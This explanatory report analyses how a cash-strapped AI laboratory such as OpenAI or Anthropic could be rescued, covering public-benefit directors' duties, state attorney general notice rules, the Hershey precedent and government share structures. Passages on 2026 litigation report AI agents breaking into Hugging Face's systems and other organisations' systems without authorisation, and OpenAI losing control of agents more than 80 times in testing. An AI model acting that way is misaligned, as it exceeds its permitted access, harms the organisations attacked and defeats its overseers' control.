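A hypothetical AI laboratory owes $40 billion, has a week of cash left and receives two offers for the whole company. The higher bidder releases models with little testing, while the lower bidder has strong safety practices. The table shows who would be paid under each offer, first when the bids are high and then when they are low.

| Bid | Creditors receive | Shareholders receive |
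|---|---|---|
| $60 billion, weak safety practices | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| $50 billion, strong safety practices | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| $35 billion, weak safety practices | $35 billion | nothing |
| $25 billion, strong safety practices | $25 billion | nothing |

With the high bids, choosing the safer buyer halves what shareholders receive. Directors of an ordinary company could defend that choice only if the lower bid was really worth more to shareholders, not simply because the buyer was safer. For example, if the $60 billion deal had less than a 50% chance of closing and shareholders would otherwise get nothing, a certain $10 billion would be worth more to them.

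PBC directors could defend either choice. If they accepted the $50 billion offer, they would want records showing that they had compared the buyers' testing, considered who might be harmed, and understood what shareholders were giving up. If they accepted the $60 billion offer, they could answer that the statute does not put safety above money. OpenAI's directors have less choice if the sale counts as a safety issue, because their charter then requires them to ignore the price.

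The directors could still be faulted for the price they accept from the safer buyer. Suppose the buyer would have paid $55 billion, but nobody asked. The directors would have given up $5 billion without making anyone safer. Under the approach that Alexander and colleagues suggested, a court might accept the choice of buyer but find it unreasonable to have given up that money.

With the low bids, shareholders get nothing either way, and choosing the safer buyer costs creditors $10 billion. In an ordinary company, creditors could sue on the company's behalf over the lost value. In a PBC, the directors could weigh the creditors' loss against the danger to everyone else. Section 365 would then treat their duties to the company as met, leaving creditors little to sue over. This interpretation rests on the statute's wording, and no court is known to have tested it.

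Refusing both offers and letting the company fail would be the hardest decision to defend. PBC directors might be able to defend it if both buyers looked dangerous, but they would have to explain why bankruptcy would leave the models with a better owner.

### Would the status slow a rescue or ease it?

MPower is good evidence that PBC status can make a rescue easier. Its directors agreed to hand the company to two lenders at a fraction of the last share price. Most shareholders objected, but a lawsuit over the deal failed before trial. When PBC directors negotiate a deal, they already have something like the special protection from lawsuits that Fannie Mae's directors had in 2008.

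The advantage over an ordinary company is smaller than it looks, though. Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim against the committee under two other protections that ordinary companies can also use. One covers deals that independent directors approve in good faith, and the other is a common charter clause that spares directors from paying damages. PBC status also removes only directors' fear of being sued, so a rescuer would still need every consent that OpenAI's or Anthropic's own rules require.

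The same protection can help a board refuse a rescue. Suppose officials offered money on condition that a laboratory drop its limits on military use. An ordinary board facing bankruptcy would struggle to justify saying no, but a PBC's board could argue that the condition would defeat the public benefit in its charter. At most PBCs, shareholders who disagreed could elect new directors. At OpenAI and Anthropic, they cannot replace a majority of the board.

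In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) study this combination of a mission and directors whom investors cannot dismiss. They say the usual criticism is that such "guardians" do too little. A 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, for instance, predicts an "amoral drift" towards profit, partly because employees own stock. In an article due out in 2026, Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir call the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic".

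Fried and Reiter think guardians can also do too much. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000 after agreeing to leave its social mission to an independent board. In July 2021 that board announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value in the dispute that followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything needed to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the board wanted. Fried and Reiter consider OpenAI's 2023 crisis a similar case, because the directors put investors at risk, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left.

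Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. He and Reiter know of only three companies with this arrangement, which is very little to generalise from. Ben & Jerry's guardians also worked with Unilever for two decades before the public break. But the episode suggests that a board can refuse for mission reasons and still lose if someone else controls the money and operations.

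Public-benefit status will probably help a rescue more often than it blocks one. Most boards will find a reason within the mission to keep the company alive on tolerable terms, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. The exception is when directors consider the rescuer dangerous, in which case their decision depends less on the statute than on who appointed them.

### Giving up the status

A company can stop being a PBC. Musk's xAI registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a similar form. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* notes that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report. By May 2024 xAI had dropped the status, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Delaware's reporting rule is weaker, since a PBC there must report only to its shareholders,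 every two years, and need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, calls the PBC "a clear and durable vehicle" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. It was more durable before 2020, when Delaware repealed the requirement for a supermajority of shareholders to approve a conversion. Now, as with other charter amendments, the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it, unless the charter requires more.

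A rescuer could not drop public-benefit status at Anthropic or OpenAI Group without the help of those who already control the company. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote would normally be enough to approve this, but the board would have to act first, and the trust elects most of its directors. At OpenAI Group, the Foundation appoints the board and must approve any change to the mission. A rescuer also could not simplify OpenAI by merging the Foundation into the business, because section 363 bars a nonprofit without stock from merging with a PBC.

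A rescuer has little reason to demand the change before a deal closes, since the statute protects directors who accept the rescuer's terms. It might want the change later. A government that planned to sell its stake, as the Treasury did after 2008, could hope for a better price if the directors had to take the highest bid.

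## What can state attorneys general stop, delay or demand?

Unlike a public benefit corporation, a charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors. If the OpenAI Foundation's directors gave up control of OpenAI for too little, the loss would fall on the people the charity exists to help, in this case everyone. Each member of the public has little at stake, and courts rarely let the public sue a charity.

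American law makes the state attorney general responsible for protecting charities. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, including California and Delaware. The role comes from England, where the Crown protected charities as "father of the country".

### Where each state gets its power

California's attorney general relies on the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI, the act covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, but it agrees in the memorandum that it holds charitable assets in California, which would make it harder for OpenAI to argue later that the state has no authority.

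The attorney general can demand documents and ask a court to block a transaction, undo it or make directors repay what the charity lost. California law also lets a court remove a charity's directors for dishonesty or gross abuse of authority.

A California court's power to remove the directors of a Delaware charity is less certain, because the law of the state of incorporation usually governs a corporation's dealings with its own directors. In its May 2025 letter to Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI declined to address arguments about the scope of his authority and which state's law applied, since the two sides were cooperating. OpenAI could still raise those arguments in a crisis.

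Delaware's position is simpler because it is the Foundation's legal home. Its attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice says that in OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity". Delaware's Court of Chancery has previously replaced the leadership of a charity that controlled a large technology company. When the businessman Howard Hughes died in 1976, he was the sole trustee of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which owned the defence contractor Hughes Aircraft. The attorney general sued over who should run the institute, and in 1984 the court appointed new trustees. They sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors the next year for about $5 billion.

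Replacing the Foundation's directors would be the most powerful remedy in either state, because the new directors would decide who sits on OpenAI Group's board. But such a case can take years, as the Hughes case did. A rescuer would worry more about an injunction, a court order that could be issued within days and stop the Foundation from signing a deal.

California's attorney general also has some control over who else can sue. In April 2025 Bonta's office refused Elon Musk "relator" status, which would have let him bring a case in the state's name. A competitor that wanted to stop a rescue on behalf of the charity would probably need the same permission.

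### The 21-day clock

Under paragraph 19 of the California memorandum, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's charter
- a charter amendment that removes or materially weakens the rights of Class N stock
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

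This list is shorter than the list of actions that need the Foundation's approval. A sale of material assets needs that approval but is not listed in paragraph 19, so OpenAI Group could perhaps sell a data-centre business without giving notice. If it sold its models and kept little, the attorney general would surely call that a change of control, a term the memorandum does not define. A bankruptcy filing is not on the list either, although attorneys general can appear in bankruptcy court.

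Under paragraph 20, a notice that omits any material fact does not count as filed and does not start the clock. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. or on a weekend counts from the next business day.

Suppose OpenAI agrees terms with a buyer on a Friday and sends the notice at 6 p.m. The 21-day review starts on Monday, so the Foundation can consent 24 days after that Friday. A week into the review, the attorney general's lawyers notice that the buyer's financing agreement is missing, and OpenAI supplies it that Wednesday. The 21 days restart from Wednesday, which makes the total wait 33 days. If OpenAI is losing $1 billion a week, it needs about $3.4 billion to survive 24 days and $4.7 billion to survive 33.

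The attorney general can also hire outside experts to review the deal, probably including an investment bank to judge the price. The Foundation has to pay their reasonable costs.

However, once the 21-day notice period has ended, the Foundation can consent even if the attorney general objects. By contrast, a California statute requires a nonprofit that runs a health facility to get the attorney general's written consent before selling it. In its letter, OpenAI cites that law and correctly says that it does not apply to OpenAI.

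The attorney general could stop a deal only by persuading a judge within the 21 days. A private negotiation is more likely. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained this way in 2025. In a rescue, they might ask for a higher price for the Foundation's shares or a promise to keep the Safety and Security Committee. They could also object publicly, which might frighten the buyer's lenders.

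An attorney general who supported the deal could let it go ahead almost immediately. The memorandum does not mention a shorter notice period, but it is a contract, so both sides could agree in writing to waive the wait. If the Foundation signed before the notice period ended without a waiver, the dispute would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A careful buyer would probably refuse to close under those circumstances.

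Delaware set out its conditions in a Statement of No Objection. Its press release mentions only "advance notice" of significant governance changes, but Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two documents gives the notice period as the same 21 days. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general also reserved the right to go to court.

| | California | Delaware |
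|---|---|---|
| Connection to the Foundation | Headquarters and charitable assets | State of incorporation |
| Form of the agreement | Memorandum signed by both sides | Statement of No Objection |
| Notice of a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | 21 days | 21 days |
| Notice of a headquarters move out of California | 21 days | None |

The two periods can run at the same time, so a second state doesn't necessarily double the delay. But California's filing rules come from its own regulations, and Delaware's period might not start on the same day.

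### How Pennsylvania stopped the sale of Hershey

The closest precedent involves the Hershey trust. Milton Hershey and his wife set up the charitable trust in 1909 to fund a school for orphans, and in 1918 he gave it control of his chocolate business. By 2002 the trust owned about a third of Hershey Foods but held about three-quarters of the votes, according to Education Week (2002). Like the OpenAI Foundation, it controlled a company it only partly owned.

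In July 2002 the trustees said they were exploring a sale. They wanted to spread their risk, because Hershey stock made up more than 58% of the trust's assets. Former pupils and residents of the town of Hershey objected. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, also objected, according to PLANSPONSOR's *State Wins Order to Block Hershey Sale*. GlobeSt's *Attorney General Moves to Block Hershey Sale* (2002) quotes him as saying he was concerned about how fast the trust was moving.

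On 12 August Fisher asked the local court that supervises trusts to make any sale conditional on its approval. On 23 August he asked it to stop the trustees from committing to a sale in the meantime. Judge Warren Morgan granted that order on 4 September, and an appeal court upheld it two weeks later in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002), which includes Morgan's opinion.

Morgan held that Fisher only needed to raise substantial legal questions and show that waiting would do less harm than going ahead. Fisher did not have to prove that the sale was unlawful. A former Hershey chief executive testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and move some work elsewhere. Final bids were due within two or three weeks, and the trust was likely to sign a day or two later. Morgan thought a completed sale would be practically impossible to reverse.

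The trustees' lawyer told the appeal court that Fisher was exceeding his authority, according to Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods*. Dante Pellegrini, one of the appeal judges, agreed. He thought an attorney general could challenge a finished agreement that broke the trust's terms, but had no right to take part in the trustees' decision. He added that nobody could judge a sale's effects until its terms were final. OpenAI could not easily use this argument, because the Foundation has agreed to show the attorneys general a deal before consenting to it.

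The chewing-gum maker Wrigley had bid about $12 billion, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes had together bid $10.2 billion. But the trustees settled out of court and voted against selling, as Komoroski recounts in a law-journal article. In October Morgan dismissed his order because there was no longer a sale to stop. He also told the trust to give the attorney general "prompt written notice" of any future plan to sell control, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. Paragraph 19 of the California memorandum is a more detailed version of that requirement.

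Fisher obtained a court order that paused the deal, and the deal collapsed during the pause, though he never won the underlying case. Local opposition may have mattered as much as the order.

The precedent would carry less weight in a rescue. Morgan stressed that Hershey was financially healthy, that the school had more money than it needed, and that a delay would not drive the bidders away. None of this would be true of an AI company with a week of cash left. A judge comparing the harms would then probably let the deal proceed, unless the attorney general could point to another buyer. Pennsylvania's rulings also do not bind judges in California or Delaware.

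The pause also left the school more dependent on one company. By 2016, Hershey stock made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, according to Fortune (2016). The OpenAI Foundation has nearly all its wealth in OpenAI, so an attorney general who delayed a sale would be risking most of the charity's money.

### What counts as a fair price

Even if an attorney general accepts that control has to change hands, the charity's compensation still has to be settled. California regulators dealt with this at Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. In 1993 Blue Cross moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public for just over $500 million. It argued that it owed the public nothing, because the nonprofit still existed and controlled the business.

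The share sale made that position awkward. It valued a fifth of WellPoint at more than $500 million, which meant the whole company was worth more than $2.5 billion, and the charity owned most of it. California's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans at the time, led long negotiations for the state. In 1996, after those talks, two new health foundations received cash and stock worth more than $3 billion.

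Fair value usually means the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when neither has to act. A market price is the best evidence. If the shares don't trade, bankers forecast the company's future cash flow and look at what buyers have paid for similar businesses. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze OpenAI's recapitalization in this way.

In a rescue the seller does have to act, so the attorney general would have to compare the offer with what the Foundation would get otherwise, possibly nothing. There is also the question of who should be paid for control. Imagine a buyer who would pay $80 billion for all of OpenAI's ordinary shares, or $100 billion if the right to appoint the board came with them:

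| How the $100 billion is divided | Foundation receives | Other shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|
| By ownership, with 21% for the Foundation | $21 billion | $79 billion |
| The $20 billion for control goes to the Foundation and the rest is divided by ownership | $36.8 billion | $63.2 billion |

An attorney general could reasonably argue for the second division because only the Foundation owns the Class N stock that carries control. Microsoft and the other investors would object, and might threaten to block any part of the deal that needed their votes.

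Petitioners made a version of this argument in 2025, when they asked Bonta to value the charity's assets as if control were changing hands. They cited Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit as evidence. OpenAI called the bid a sham and said it was also irrelevant because the nonprofit was keeping control. If a rescue gave OpenAI a new owner, the company could no longer argue that the nonprofit was keeping control.

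### What the attorneys general have done since October 2025

Neither attorney general is known to have gone to court to enforce the 2025 agreements. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of nothing that had triggered the 21-day notice. The California memorandum requires senior OpenAI staff to be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board to be available twice a year. Nothing about those meetings is public.

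The relationship worsened after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general from other states told Altman to preserve evidence (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September. Delaware had also served a subpoena by 2 November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

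On 16 November California sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and does not include charity law among its stated grounds. It alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

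The penalties are likely to be small for a company of OpenAI's size. California's unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 incidents would cost at most $200,000 if each counted as one violation. Not For Private Gain reports more than 17,000 separate actions in the Hugging Face attack. If a court counted every one, the maximum would be about $43 million. An injunction that restricted how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more, and a rescuer would inherit it.

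The lawsuit puts Bonta in an odd position because his office, which is supposed to protect the Foundation's property, is asking a court to fine the Foundation. He could fairly answer that charities have to obey the law like anyone else. In a rescue, his office could offer to settle the case in return for conditions on the deal.

The complaint's most important allegation for a rescue is that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also highlights the charge that the company obstructed the investigation. Lawyers who believe these allegations would read OpenAI's notice of a sale closely and could restart the 21-day clock if they found anything missing.

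### Why Anthropic is different

A rescuer of Anthropic would not have to give either attorney general this notice, because no charity controls the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is almost certainly not a charitable trust. A charitable trust can serve only charitable purposes, and the LTBT's trustees must consider stockholders' profits as well as the mission.

Delaware leaves enforcement of a non-charitable purpose trust to people named in the trust document or appointed by a court. At Anthropic, the company and some long-standing stockholders have that right. An attorney general could argue that a trust meant to benefit humanity is really a charity, but would struggle to win such an unusual case in the few days before a rescue.

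Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not give Delaware's attorney general a role, since only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests. The attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of any corporation that abuses its powers, but that remedy is poorly suited to improving the terms of a rescue.

The states still have the same powers over Anthropic as over any business. California could enforce its AI safety law or bring a nuisance case like the one against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Attorneys general can also sue to block a merger on competition grounds. Some charities own Anthropic shares, and the officials who supervise those charities could object if the shares were sold for too little, but the charities do not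 control the company.

Anthropic's rescuers would therefore avoid a wait of at least three weeks, but no state official would have a specific duty to ask whether the public was getting a good deal.

### Public protection or a local veto?

State oversight is most useful when everyone else wants to sign a deal quickly. In a rescue of OpenAI, federal officials would want to prevent a crash and the buyer would want a low price. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company that needs the money. An attorney general would be freer than any of them to argue for the charity. That independence mattered in 2025, when the attorneys general helped keep the nonprofit in control.

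But these officials answer to voters in two states, while a collapse of OpenAI would hurt lenders and suppliers across the country. In the Hershey case, a candidate for governor stopped a sale partly to protect jobs in one town. The California memorandum also mentions local jobs and tax revenue, and it requires the same notice for moving the headquarters as for selling the company. A Texas buyer could offer the Foundation excellent terms and still face opposition in California.

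An attorney general would need a judge's agreement to block a deal and would also have to consider the charity's finances, so the fear of a local veto is overstated. If the only buyer offers $40 billion for OpenAI, the Foundation's 21% is worth $8.4 billion. An auction might raise the price to $60 billion and the Foundation's share to $12.6 billion. But if there is a 50% chance that the buyer leaves during the delay and the Foundation gets nothing, waiting is worth $6.3 billion on average. At these prices, delay makes sense only if the chance of losing the buyer is less than one in three.

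The threat of a lawsuit could still drive away a nervous buyer before any judge had ruled. But no attorney general would want the blame for bankrupting OpenAI, so the most likely outcome is a hurried negotiation in which both states waive most of the 21 days in exchange for a few conditions. Unless the federal government found a way to override state law, federal officials would do well to call both offices before the Foundation had anything to sign.

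## What would happen if the government tried to buy in?

The government would need the fewest consents at both OpenAI and Anthropic if it bought preferred stock without votes. At OpenAI, this would speed up a rescue by leaving the Foundation almost nothing to sign and the attorneys general almost nothing to review. Shares with votes would need more consents and give the government little influence, because ordinary votes do not choose most of the directors at either company.

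### Preferred stock without votes

Officials could use the preferred stock that the Treasury bought from banks in 2008 as a model. On those terms, OpenAI would pay $5 billion a year in dividends for the first five years on a $100 billion investment. The Treasury would also get warrants to buy $15 billion of common stock, or about 1.2% of the company at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion.

| Whose consent? | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
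|---|---|---|
| The board | Yes; the Foundation appoints every director | Yes; the trust elects four of the seven directors |
| The Foundation or the trust | Not under the California memorandum, if the stock has no vote on directors | No, though the trustees may be entitled to notice |
| Shareholders | Only if the charter has to change or an investor's contract includes a veto | Only if the charter has to change, and then the founders decide |
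| Attorneys general | No, unless the deal amounts to a change of control | No |

A company can issue only the kinds of stock that its charter allows. Many charters authorise "blank-cheque" preferred stock, whose terms the directors can set later without asking shareholders. AIG's board used such stock in 2008. If Anthropic's charter has such a clause, four directors could approve the government's investment in an evening. Otherwise the founders would also have to vote for it.

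An earlier obstacle at Anthropic is probably gone. The charter that loops read in October protected some investors against dilution from certain new stock unless the director elected by preferred shareholders approved the stock. Anthropic replaced that charter when it listed its shares.

Morley and colleagues describe the trustees' right to advance notice of key board actions that may materially affect the business. A $100 billion government investment could easily be such an action, if that right survived later changes to the charter. Notice would give the trustees time to object or replace directors, but no veto.

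Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares would suit the warrants well. If the Treasury took warrants on this class, it would not need to promise not to vote its shares. According to Anthropic, the technology companies that bought Class N shares in November paid the same price as the public paid for Class A. Class N shares generally convert into voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the Treasury could later sell its stake on the stock market at the full price.

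Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires a shareholder vote before a company privately sells new common stock at a discount if the new stock equals 20% or more of its existing shares. Warrants on $15 billion of stock would be far below that limit. A larger purchase might exceed it, but Nasdaq can waive the vote if delay would endanger the company. The New York Stock Exchange's rules allowed a similar exception for Bear Stearns.

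This rule does not apply to OpenAI yet. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* quotes the company's June statement that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". A quick sale of stock to the government would probably also be easier while OpenAI is private.

The Treasury's right to elect two directors after six missed dividends conflicts with the Foundation's control of OpenAI's board. It would also cause a problem at Anthropic, where the trust's directors must make up a majority. The trust has four of the seven seats there, so adding two government directors would leave it with four of nine. It would then need two more seats, giving it six of eleven, to restore its majority.

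Officials could instead let the company pay its dividends in more preferred stock. If OpenAI paid no cash for five years, the government's $100 billion claim would grow at 5% a year to about $128 billion. The government could also ask for an observer, who attends board meetings but cannot vote. Neither step would require changing who appoints the directors.

### Ordinary shares in OpenAI

Suppose the government wants ordinary shares for its $100 billion. The share of the company it gets depends on the "pre-money" value, which is what the two sides agree the company is worth before the investment. If that value is $852 billion, for example, the company is worth $952 billion afterwards, and the government owns 100/952, or 10.5%.

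The figures below are illustrative. They assume the Foundation starts with 21%, its approximate stake after the March 2026 funding round, and exclude all warrants.

| Pre-money value | Government's stake | Foundation's stake | Directors the Foundation appoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion | 7.4% | 19.4% | All |
| $852 billion | 10.5% | 18.8% | All |
| $100 billion | 50% | 10.5% | All |
| $25.2 billion | 79.9% | 4.2% | All |

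Starting from the 26% it held in October 2025, the Foundation would be left with 23.3% in the second row and 5.2% in the last. The final column would not change, because the right to appoint directors comes with the Class N stock.

The first row of the table is already optimistic. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI had collected about $11 billion of the money it was seeking at a $1.25 trillion valuation and had extended the round. The article appears on a minor technology site, but it offers the plausible explanation that investors can now compare OpenAI's price with the accounts of a listed competitor. If private investors hesitate at that price while OpenAI is growing, the government would pay much less in a rescue.

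The stake in the last row is modeled on the government's stake in AIG. A purchase that size would probably require a change to OpenAI's charter, because the company would have to issue about four new shares for every existing one. Lawyers could argue either way about whether it would also be a change of control, because the government would own four-fifths of the company but couldn't appoint a director. A cautious Foundation would give the attorneys general their 21 days' notice.

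The government could make some use of the rule that lets two-thirds of shareholders remove a director. With 79.9%, it could remove directors on its own, as long as its shares carried that vote. With 50%, it would need another 16.7 percentage points. If the Foundation opposed the removal, the government would need support from about two in five of the shares held by Microsoft, employees and other investors, who would have 39.5% between them.

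But at three directors a year, removing all nine would take two years. The Foundation would fill each empty seat, and it is unclear whether it could reappoint the directors who had just been removed. This would be of little use to a government that needed a friendly board within days, although some outside directors might resign before facing a public vote.

The Foundation could keep its Class N stock and agree by contract to appoint one director chosen by the Treasury. This would not amend the charter, so it probably would not start the 21-day notice period by itself. The new director, like every other director, would have to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

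### Ordinary shares in Anthropic

In most companies, a buyer can gain control by buying enough shares. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each, where $102 million buys 51% of the shares and the power to replace the board. The government could not gain that power over Anthropic by buying its Class A shares, however much it spent.

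If the government acquired 79.9% of the Class A votes, it would have about 39.9% of the general vote, because Class A carries only 49.9%. It would elect none of the trust's four directors, and it could not elect the other three because the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

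The exception is a deadlock among the founders, when their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The government's 79.9% of Class A would then give it 79.9% of the general vote, enough to elect three directors, though the trust would still have four.

Anthropic is listed, so the government could buy its shares without consent from anyone at the company. That would not rescue Anthropic, because the money would go to the shareholders who sold. Anthropic's shares rose from $83 to $88.91 in their first two days, and Zinner points out that this trading did not change how much the company had raised. To put cash into Anthropic, the government would have to buy new shares, and the board would have to agree to issue them.

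New non-voting shares would give the government the same financial return as Class A shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that price, $100 billion of new shares would give the government 6.25% of the company. In a crisis the price would be lower, so the same amount would buy a larger stake, but the founders and the trust would keep the same powers.

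A government that wants influence would therefore have to write it into the investment agreement. In 2008 the banks accepted limits on dividends, share buybacks and executive pay in return for the Treasury's money. Anthropic could accept limits on its spending or promise regular safety reports without changing who elects its directors. The government could enforce such promises in court, although suing a company it had just rescued would put its own money at risk.

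The government's August 2025 deal with Intel is a more recent model. The government took about a tenth of the chipmaker in exchange for grants it had already promised. It received voting shares but no board seat, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It wanted a financial stake more than control, and Anthropic's rules would be much less of an obstacle to an investor with that aim.

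### Terms that a charity could defend

Dilution would cost existing shareholders, including the Foundation, only if the government paid too little for its shares. If OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion and the government buys $100 billion of new shares at that valuation, the Foundation's stake falls from 21% to 19.4%, but the company has another $100 billion in cash, so the stake is still worth $262.5 billion.

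In another illustrative case, OpenAI would be worth $200 billion if it survived, not counting the new money, but the government buys in at a valuation of only $25.2 billion. At $200 billion, the Foundation's 21% would be worth $42 billion. After the deal, it owns 4.2% of a company worth $300 billion including the new money, a stake worth $12.7 billion. The low price has cost it about $29 billion. But if the alternative was a bankruptcy that left shareholders with nothing, the deal has left it $12.7 billion better off.

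The Foundation's directors manage charitable assets, so they would have to be able to defend that choice to an attorney general. They would need evidence that they had looked for a better offer and had independent advice on what the Foundation would get in a bankruptcy. Microsoft's acceptance of the same price would not be enough. The directors' evidence would be more convincing if they had used a committee of members who do not also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

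Even if the deal did not formally need the Foundation's approval, the Foundation's directors could not ignore the price. The Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's board at any time, so an attorney general could reasonably ask why it let directors it had appointed sell shares too cheaply.

Non-voting preferred stock would make the price easier to defend, because nobody would have to agree on what the whole company is worth. The government would put in $100 billion and get a claim for $100 billion. Only the warrants, a small part of the deal, would require a share price.

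The next table shows what the Foundation's stake would be worth after a $100 billion rescue, depending on how well OpenAI recovered. It leaves out dividends, warrants and any other debts OpenAI might have.

| OpenAI's later value | Government holds preferred stock | Government holds 50% in ordinary shares | Government holds 79.9% in ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | Nothing | $8.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
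| $150 billion | $10.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $6.3 billion |
| $1 trillion | $189 billion | $105 billion | $42 billion |

Preferred stock is the worst of the three instruments for the Foundation if OpenAI barely recovers, because the government collects its $100 billion first, but the best once the company is worth more than about $200 billion. Directors who expect a strong recovery should therefore prefer it, and it is also the quickest to approve. Those who doubt the recovery will be strong might ask the government to share the risk by taking ordinary shares.

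Anthropic has no controlling charity with an investment to protect. The special shares that give the trust and the founders control have no economic value to dilute. But the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so they would lose money, like other shareholders, if the government bought in at a low price.

### Banks that did not fit the standard terms

Legal form also caused difficulties in the bank programme that began in October 2008. The Treasury's first terms suited banks with listed shares, and other institutions had to wait until officials had designed separate terms for them.

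| Institution | Problem with the standard terms | What the Treasury offered to buy | Terms published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank without listed shares | No market price for common-stock warrants | Preferred stock, with warrants for more preferred stock | November 2008 |
| S corporation | Can have only one class of stock | Subordinated debt | January 2009 |
| Mutual bank | Has no shareholders | Subordinated debt, if it had no subsidiary that could issue stock | April 2009 |
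| Credit union | Belongs to its members and was not eligible for the bank programme | Subordinated debt, under a separate programme | February 2010 |

An S corporation pays no federal income tax because its owners pay tax on its profits. It loses that treatment if it issues a second class of stock, and preferred stock would usually count as one. The Treasury therefore lent to banks that were S corporations through subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its depositors and other lenders.

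The Treasury tried to keep the cost about the same for banks organized as S corporations as for other banks. Interest reduces taxable income and dividends do not, so the Treasury charged S corporations 7.7% interest, while other banks paid a 5% dividend. At the 35% corporate tax rate of the time, 7.7% interest cost a borrower about 5% after tax. After five years the interest rate rose to 13.8%, or about 9% after tax, which matched the 9% dividend that other banks paid.

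Only a few dozen of the 707 institutions in the programme were S corporations, and very few mutual banks took part. The late terms were probably only part of the reason. By April 2009 the worst of the panic had passed, and Congress had added restrictions on executive pay that made the money less attractive.

Credit unions waited longest for Treasury capital. The Treasury's Community Development Capital Initiative was open only to lenders that mainly served poorer communities, and it charged them 2% for the first eight years. Few other credit unions could have used the money, because the law let only those serving low-income members count such debt towards their required capital. By September 2010 the programme had invested about $570 million in 84 institutions, including roughly $70 million in 48 credit unions.

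These delays are weak evidence that a rescue of an AI company would take months. The Treasury was writing standard terms for thousands of small institutions, and it dealt with the large banks first because their failure was more dangerous. For AIG, officials put together a special deal in about a day.

To buy into OpenAI, the government would invest in OpenAI Group, which for this purpose is an ordinary stock company, as is Anthropic. Officials could start from the 2008 terms for listed banks and remove the clauses that conflict with each company's control rights. The OpenAI Foundation, like a mutual bank, has no shares to sell, so officials who wanted to support it would have to lend it money or make a grant.

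### The 5% proposal

The government has already discussed owning part of OpenAI, though not as a rescue. On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had talked to the Trump administration about giving the government 5% of the company, and had suggested that other American AI companies do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify the report and said it was unclear whether the other companies would agree (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026).

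*OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) described the talks as early-stage, but Bloomberg had reported in June that OpenAI first raised the idea with the White House more than a year before. Trump then confirmed the discussions and said such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing".

The timing suggests why OpenAI might give away stock. A week earlier, it had delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. The government had also just lifted an order that had led Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models. Reuters noted that a stake could improve OpenAI's relations with an administration that was taking a larger role in regulating AI.

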